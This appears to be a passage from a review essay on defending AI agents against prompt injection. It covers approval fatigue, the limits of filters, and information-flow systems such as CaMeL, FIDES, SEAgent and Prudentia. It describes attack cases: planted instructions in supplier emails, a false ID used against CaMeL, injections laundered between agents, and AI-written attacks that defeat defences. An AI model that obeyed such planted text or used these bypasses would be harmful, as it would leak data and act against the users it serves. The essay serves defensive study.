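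Yan's experiment measured how people decide when the screen does explain the action in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the task. Participants who decided on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. In a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants. The ten included all seven that exceeded the task, and participants approved those 46.1% of the time.

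A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group received about 11 requests per person instead of 18, so fatigue from the number of requests can't explain its higher approval rate. Part of the difference may be selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see requests for it.

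Approval wasn't always a mistake. Some participants may have been glad of the extra help, and no real money was at stake. No attacker was involved, but the results suggest that one would imitate requests that sound like part of the job, because people were most willing to approve those. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let the agent read their bank transactions.

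Evidence that users tire of reviewing requests comes from people who use agents for longer than an 11-minute experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents damage.

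Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people examine requests depends on time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A system trained on a tired employee's approvals would approve the kinds of request that the employee had stopped reading.

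### When imperfect checks help

Supporters of Zero Trust can accept these results and reply that security has never depended on perfect checks. A filter that stops half of all malicious emails forces the attacker to write more of them, and the company can learn of an attack from each one it stops. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the attacks Google found on the public web were of this kind.

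In their tests, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working text against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 46 with PIGuard. With GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. These medians leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate the protection somewhat. The filter makes the attack tedious, in the terms of Anthropic's guide, but an attacker who can run the same model and filter privately will hardly notice a few dozen extra queries.

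Adapting an attack to a particular defence also takes less expertise than it used to. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, found their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

The reply is much stronger if the company's filter is private, because the attacker then can't test emails without sending them to the company. A filter that catches half of malicious emails, each independently of the others, would have less than a 0.1% chance of missing ten in a row. The first email it catches gives the company time to respond, but this helps only if someone acts on the alarm and the response still works when the next email comes from a new address.

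With a hundred false alarms for each true one, the response to an alarm must also cause little disruption to legitimate mail. The company could hold a flagged reply as a draft until the employee has read it, whereas shutting down the assistant at every alarm would do more harm than most attacks. Early warning also helps more when damage accumulates, as with a series of fraudulent refunds, than when a single email does all the harm.

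Adding checks stops fewer attacks than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model would follow 10% without the filter, multiplying gives a 1% success rate, but this assumes that the two failures are unrelated. An adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past the filter and that the model also follows. Nasr and colleagues found such text even against several detectors combined.

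## Whether data-based enforcement closes the gap, and at what cost

Information-flow control uses ordinary code to block actions based on where the data behind them came from. Unlike filters and reviewing models, it doesn't have to recognise an attack, so the attacker's wording of the email makes no difference. But it also blocks legitimate work that depends on outside data, and some agents do a lot of that work.

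### How CaMeL runs a task

Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and others published CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It keeps planning apart from reading, as in Willison's dual LLM pattern, and writes the plan as a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a Python program containing every tool call the task may need. It never sees the contents of an email, file or web page.
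2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
3. Where the program needs to understand some text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each variable depends on.
5. Before each tool call, fixed policies compare the origins of the call's arguments, and who may read them, with what the call would do. The interpreter then makes the call or refuses it.

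For the supplier-mail assistant, the program might look like this:

```
price_list = open_file("price_list.pdf")
for email in read_mail(day="today"):
    if email.sender in supplier_register():
        answer = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", email.body)
        send_email(to=email.sender, body=answer,
                   attachment=price_list)
```

Suppose supplier A has written. When the program reaches the last line, its variables could carry these labels:

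| Value | Origin | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached price list | Company drive | Yes | Employee and all registered suppliers |
| Recipient | Email header, matched with the register | Yes, if the mail system verifies senders | Employee and supplier A |
| Body of the email | Supplier A | No | Employee and supplier A |
| Drafted answer | Quarantined model, from A's email | No | Employee and supplier A |

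A policy for outgoing mail could require that the recipient be trusted and allowed to read everything in the message. Supplier A meets both conditions, so the reply goes out. If the email being answered contains a hidden request for the contracts, only the quarantined model reads that request. The model can write a strange reply, but it can't open a contract, and no line of the program opens one.

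The labels also stop a leak that the narrowest permissions in the earlier example allowed, in which supplier A got the assistant to reveal supplier B's quoted price. Suppose the program gives both suppliers' emails to the quarantined model at once. The draft then depends on both, and only people who may read both may read the draft:

{employee, A} ∩ {employee, B} = {employee}.

The interpreter blocks sending the draft to either supplier, even if the model has reworded the price. It would also block a harmless draft, because it can't determine which email the model used. The program therefore has to handle one email at a time, as the example does.

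The contract request that passed six access checks fails here too. If the employee asks to compare an offer with a contract, the program opens the contract, and an injection may get the contract's terms into the reply. But the reply inherits the contract's list of permitted readers, so it can't be sent to an address the attacker registered yesterday. This works only if someone has given the contract a correct list. If the list includes only the purchasing department, the assistant can't discuss the contract even with the supplier who signed it.

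### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add one. If the program sends a price list when a supplier asks for one and a drawing otherwise, the supplier can choose only between those two actions.

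The guarantee doesn't cover what the quarantined model writes, so a false summary of an offer would still reach the employee. It also assumes that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a malicious user or a tool whose description contains an attack.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) reports an attack that works within these limits. The owner of a smart home tells the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans two calls, one to read the message and one to grant access. The attacker inserts a false ID into the message, and the agent gives the wrong person access.

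The agent made exactly the calls the owner asked for, and the attacker changed only an argument. Ji and colleagues present this as a way around CaMeL, but CaMeL relies on its policies to check arguments. A policy requiring the ID to come from a trusted source would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the daughter if her ID appeared only in the message.

### CaMeL in tests by others

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, gives results for CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks without an attack, while the rival completed 59. During attacks, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and the rival completed 356.

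The experimenters had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, and they had an interest in CaMeL doing poorly. CaMeL is also easy to handicap by accident. An ordinary agent can infer the format of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's privileged model must write the code that handles the output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool, as CaMeL's designers had done. They consider this a modest amount of work that a company would do once for each set of tools.

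Their own tests, on different tasks, suggest a smaller loss. They used AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent divides professional tasks among four specialised agents. Putting CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so this study isn't independent either. But a smaller loss for stronger models is plausible, because they should be better at writing a whole program without seeing the data.

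Some tasks remain difficult however well the model writes code, because the plan depends on something the agent learns while working. In *Kaer* (2026), a planner for teams of agents receives only a standard failure message when an agent gets stuck. The tasks it can't solve typically need a detail discovered during the work, such as where some data is stored. When the designers let agents report that location in free text, the system completed those tasks, but an injection could also reach the planner through that text.

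Computer use is an extreme case because the planner has to plan without seeing what will appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL optimised for computer use averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches per plan, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. More branches let the agent handle more situations, but they also give an attacker more paths within the plan to choose from.

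### An injection that crosses from one agent to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent had the text summarised and put the summary into its request to a notification agent.

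The notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the outside address. The other two agents had both followed their plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely put results into their instructions to each other.

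Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for anything that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can't read the second channel, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent had all crossed from one agent to another.

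The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The test therefore can't show that CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 safer, although the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against that model. They also ran every version without data policies, so their results measure only protection of the plan.

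### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which Microsoft researchers designed to let the agent keep planning as it works. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a second label for who may read it. The software around each tool attaches these labels and can label individual fields of an email separately. Anything the agent derives from labelled data inherits its restrictions.

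Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables hidden from the planning model and uses a quarantined model to read it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planning model can also open a variable and read the text itself. After that, FIDES treats the planning model's context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments. The planning model can therefore read a surprising email and change its plan, as long as the new plan needs no such action.

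The planner can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Because the answer is too short to contain an instruction, a company could let the planner act on it even though it came from untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data can't flow directly into places an outsider may read. This doesn't cover what someone could infer from the order of the agent's actions. If the assistant emails a supplier only when a secret budget is above €10,000, a supplier who gets the email could learn something about the budget. Preventing these indirect leaks would mean blocking nearly every outside action once the agent had read anything secret.

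On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. Both figures exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged. Some of the excluded cases were attacks that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions, which is the kind of harm that critics of access control emphasize.

The zero is also partly a result of how the data was labeled. A field was marked as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is reasonable for testing enforcement, but a company has no list of the places where attackers will write. If it labels a shared folder as trusted and an outsider can add files to it, FIDES will treat the outsider's files as trusted.

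Adding labels and policies to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so the hidden variables in FIDES mainly help the agent complete more tasks. Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84.3% of tasks without policies and 41.9% with them, while FIDES completed 50.0%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16. Costa and colleagues also report that task completion was only 6.3% lower than with an unprotected agent, but they measured this with o1 and with the policy checks off, so the figure leaves out the losses from tasks that the policies would have blocked.

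### Fixed labels on tools

Ji and colleagues propose a simpler system, SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which individual users and programs cannot override a central policy. It labels each tool, agent and database once, instead of labelling each piece of data. A tool's labels include whether it reaches outside the company, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive its action is, and whether anyone has vetted the information it returns. A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them.

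While agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools pass information to which agents and which tools those agents then call. Its policies forbid certain paths through this graph. One policy blocks a moderately or highly sensitive change if unvetted outside information appears earlier on the path. Another blocks outgoing email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas a Zero Trust gateway would normally deny it.

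These labels are easier to maintain but much coarser. If the company labels its mailbox tool as external and unvetted, and sending mail as a sensitive action, the supplier-mail assistant can't reply to anyone after reading the morning's mail. Labelling the mailbox as trusted would let the assistant reply, but mail from strangers would then be treated as trusted too.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against the undefended agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured useful work on a different test, API-Bank, as the share of tool calls that matched the correct answer. SEAgent scored higher than the undefended agent on tasks with one tool or three or more, and lower on tasks with two. It took about as long as the undefended agent because each policy check adds a few milliseconds.

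SEAgent wrongly blocked only two API-Bank tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say a real deployment could avoid this by labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would also let in the attacks the policy is meant to stop.

### Security and useful work together

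| System | Attacks that succeeded: without defence → with defence | Useful work: without defence → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, adapted rerun in *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo: 0 of 629 with defence | AgentDojo: 29 of 97 tasks (29.9%) with defence |
| CaMeL in each agent, five models | Multi-agent AgentDojo: 12.9% → 0.2% | AssetOpsBench: 21.6 points lower |
| Multi-CaMeL, five models | Multi-agent AgentDojo: 12.9% → 0.0% | AssetOpsBench: 24.8 points lower |
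| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo: 152 → 0, after corrections | AgentDojo: 84.3% → 50.0% of tasks |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo: 39.1% → 0.0% | API-Bank: 63–79% → 68–75% of calls correct, depending on the number of tools |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems. The 29.9% for CaMeL and the 50.0% for FIDES come from different experimenters and different versions of the code. SEAgent's figures for useful work can't be compared with the others, because API-Bank counts correct calls instead of completed tasks and contains no attacks. SEAgent's loss of useful work may well be larger on AgentDojo, where many tasks require the agent to read outside content and then change something.

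All the attack figures come from fixed attacks. This matters less here than it did for filters, because the enforcement doesn't depend on wording. But an adaptive attacker would look for a wrong label, an exception in a policy or a useful branch in the plan, and AgentDojo's stock attacks don't target those weaknesses.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped design FIDES, think that comparisons with an undefended agent exaggerate the loss of useful work. They put the loss from CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo at up to 30%, but the undefended agent in these comparisons sends money and deletes files without asking anyone, which a careful company wouldn't allow. In their tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing an approval.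 FIDES completed 50.1% without one, because it asks only when an action breaks a policy.

This is a good argument for a company that would otherwise require approvals, but one whose employees have switched approvals off will compare FIDES with the unrestricted agent and see a large loss.

Hiding untrusted text can even help an agent finish its work during an attack. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, on simulated websites containing text planted to divert a browser agent. With o4-mini on a copy of Reddit, the ordinary agent completed 36.1% of its tasks and Prudentia completed 63.9%, because the planted text no longer distracted the model. However, every user task was to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

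### When the email decides the action

Suppose the purchasing employee says, "Do what the supplier's email asks." Supplier A asks the company to send a valve drawing to A's new workshop and gives the address. The next day, someone who has taken over A's mailbox sends the same request with a different address.

A policy that uses only labels receives the following information:

decision = policy(tool, origin of the choice, origin of the recipient, origin of the file name).

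On both days the tool is outgoing mail, and the other three entries are "supplier A". A fixed policy returns the same decision for the same inputs, so it must allow both requests or block both. More precise labels wouldn't help, because the two emails have the same origin. The requests differ in whether the address belongs to the supplier, and no label records that.

Costa and colleagues encountered this problem in AgentDojo's banking tasks, several of which tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment or change of address once the agent has read the file. The researchers consider these failures intended behavior.

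They also sorted all the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Based on their percentages, this is true of about 20 of the 97 tasks, including 5% of the office tasks but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. FIDES can handle some of them with yes-or-no questions. A purchasing department may have a larger share of such tasks, since suppliers usually write because they want something done.

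Confidentiality labels would reduce the problem, because they would still block the request if it concerned a contract that supplier A may not read. The company could also treat mail from registered suppliers as trusted, which would let the honest request through and still block requests from strangers. But the integrity label would then depend on checking the sender's identity, so anyone who controlled A's mailbox could get past it, as they could any other identity check.

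The planner could also give the quarantined model a menu of four choices: send the price list, send a drawing to the address on file, confirm a delivery date, or pass the email to the employee. The supplier's text then contributes at most two bits to the decision. An attacker can still pick the most harmful item, so the company still has to estimate a blast radius, though a much smaller one. The new workshop's address isn't on the menu, so the honest request goes to the employee.

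### What asking the user adds

The employee may know things that the labels can't record, such as whether the supplier has mentioned a new workshop. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish two ways of asking the employee. With approval, the employee allows one action that a policy would otherwise block. With endorsement, the employee reads a piece of untrusted data and declares it trusted. The agent can then act on that data without asking again, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

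Prudentia shows the planning model which actions the policies restrict and lets it choose when to request endorsement. With o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.7% FIDES completed. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without a human decision, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

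Endorsement requires fewer decisions than approving each action, but each decision carries more risk. If the supplier's email contains white text on a white background, the employee may endorse a hidden eleventh job along with the ten visible ones. An employee who approved actions one at a time would at least see a request to email a contract to an unfamiliar address. An endorsement screen should therefore display the exact text the model will read, and endorsing one paragraph would be safer than endorsing the whole email.

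Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants. They counted the actions that would have needed permission and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the injected ones. Assuming that a person would stop the injected ones is generous, given how often participants in Yan's experiment approved unrequested actions. Fewer permission requests should reduce fatigue, but those that remain are the hard ones, where a legitimate action and an attack look alike.

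Labels can still improve those questions. Ordinary code decides when Prudentia must ask, so an injection can't make it skip the question. The screen could also show that the address came from today's email and not from the supplier register, which is much more useful than showing a raw command. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying origins but leave the design to future work. Even then, the employee may not know whether the workshop is real and may have to call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

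### Use in products

In May 2026, McKerchar wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a piece for the security company Sophos, that nobody had produced a production-ready version of CaMeL. He said the mainstream agent programs Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI had adopted neither CaMeL nor the dual LLM pattern. He therefore advised companies to rely on the assume-breach approach for now.

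However, information-flow control has moved from research code into a supported product. On 20 May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Developers can now add a layer that labels content by integrity and confidentiality and carries the labels through tool calls. They still have to decide which of their data sources to trust and which actions to restrict, and the release doesn't add CaMeL to any of the programs McKerchar listed.

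Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* uses the GitHub attack as one of its two main examples. Unlike Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session, labels would let the agent read both repositories and explain the difference to the user. The software would block the agent only from posting private code where the public can read it.
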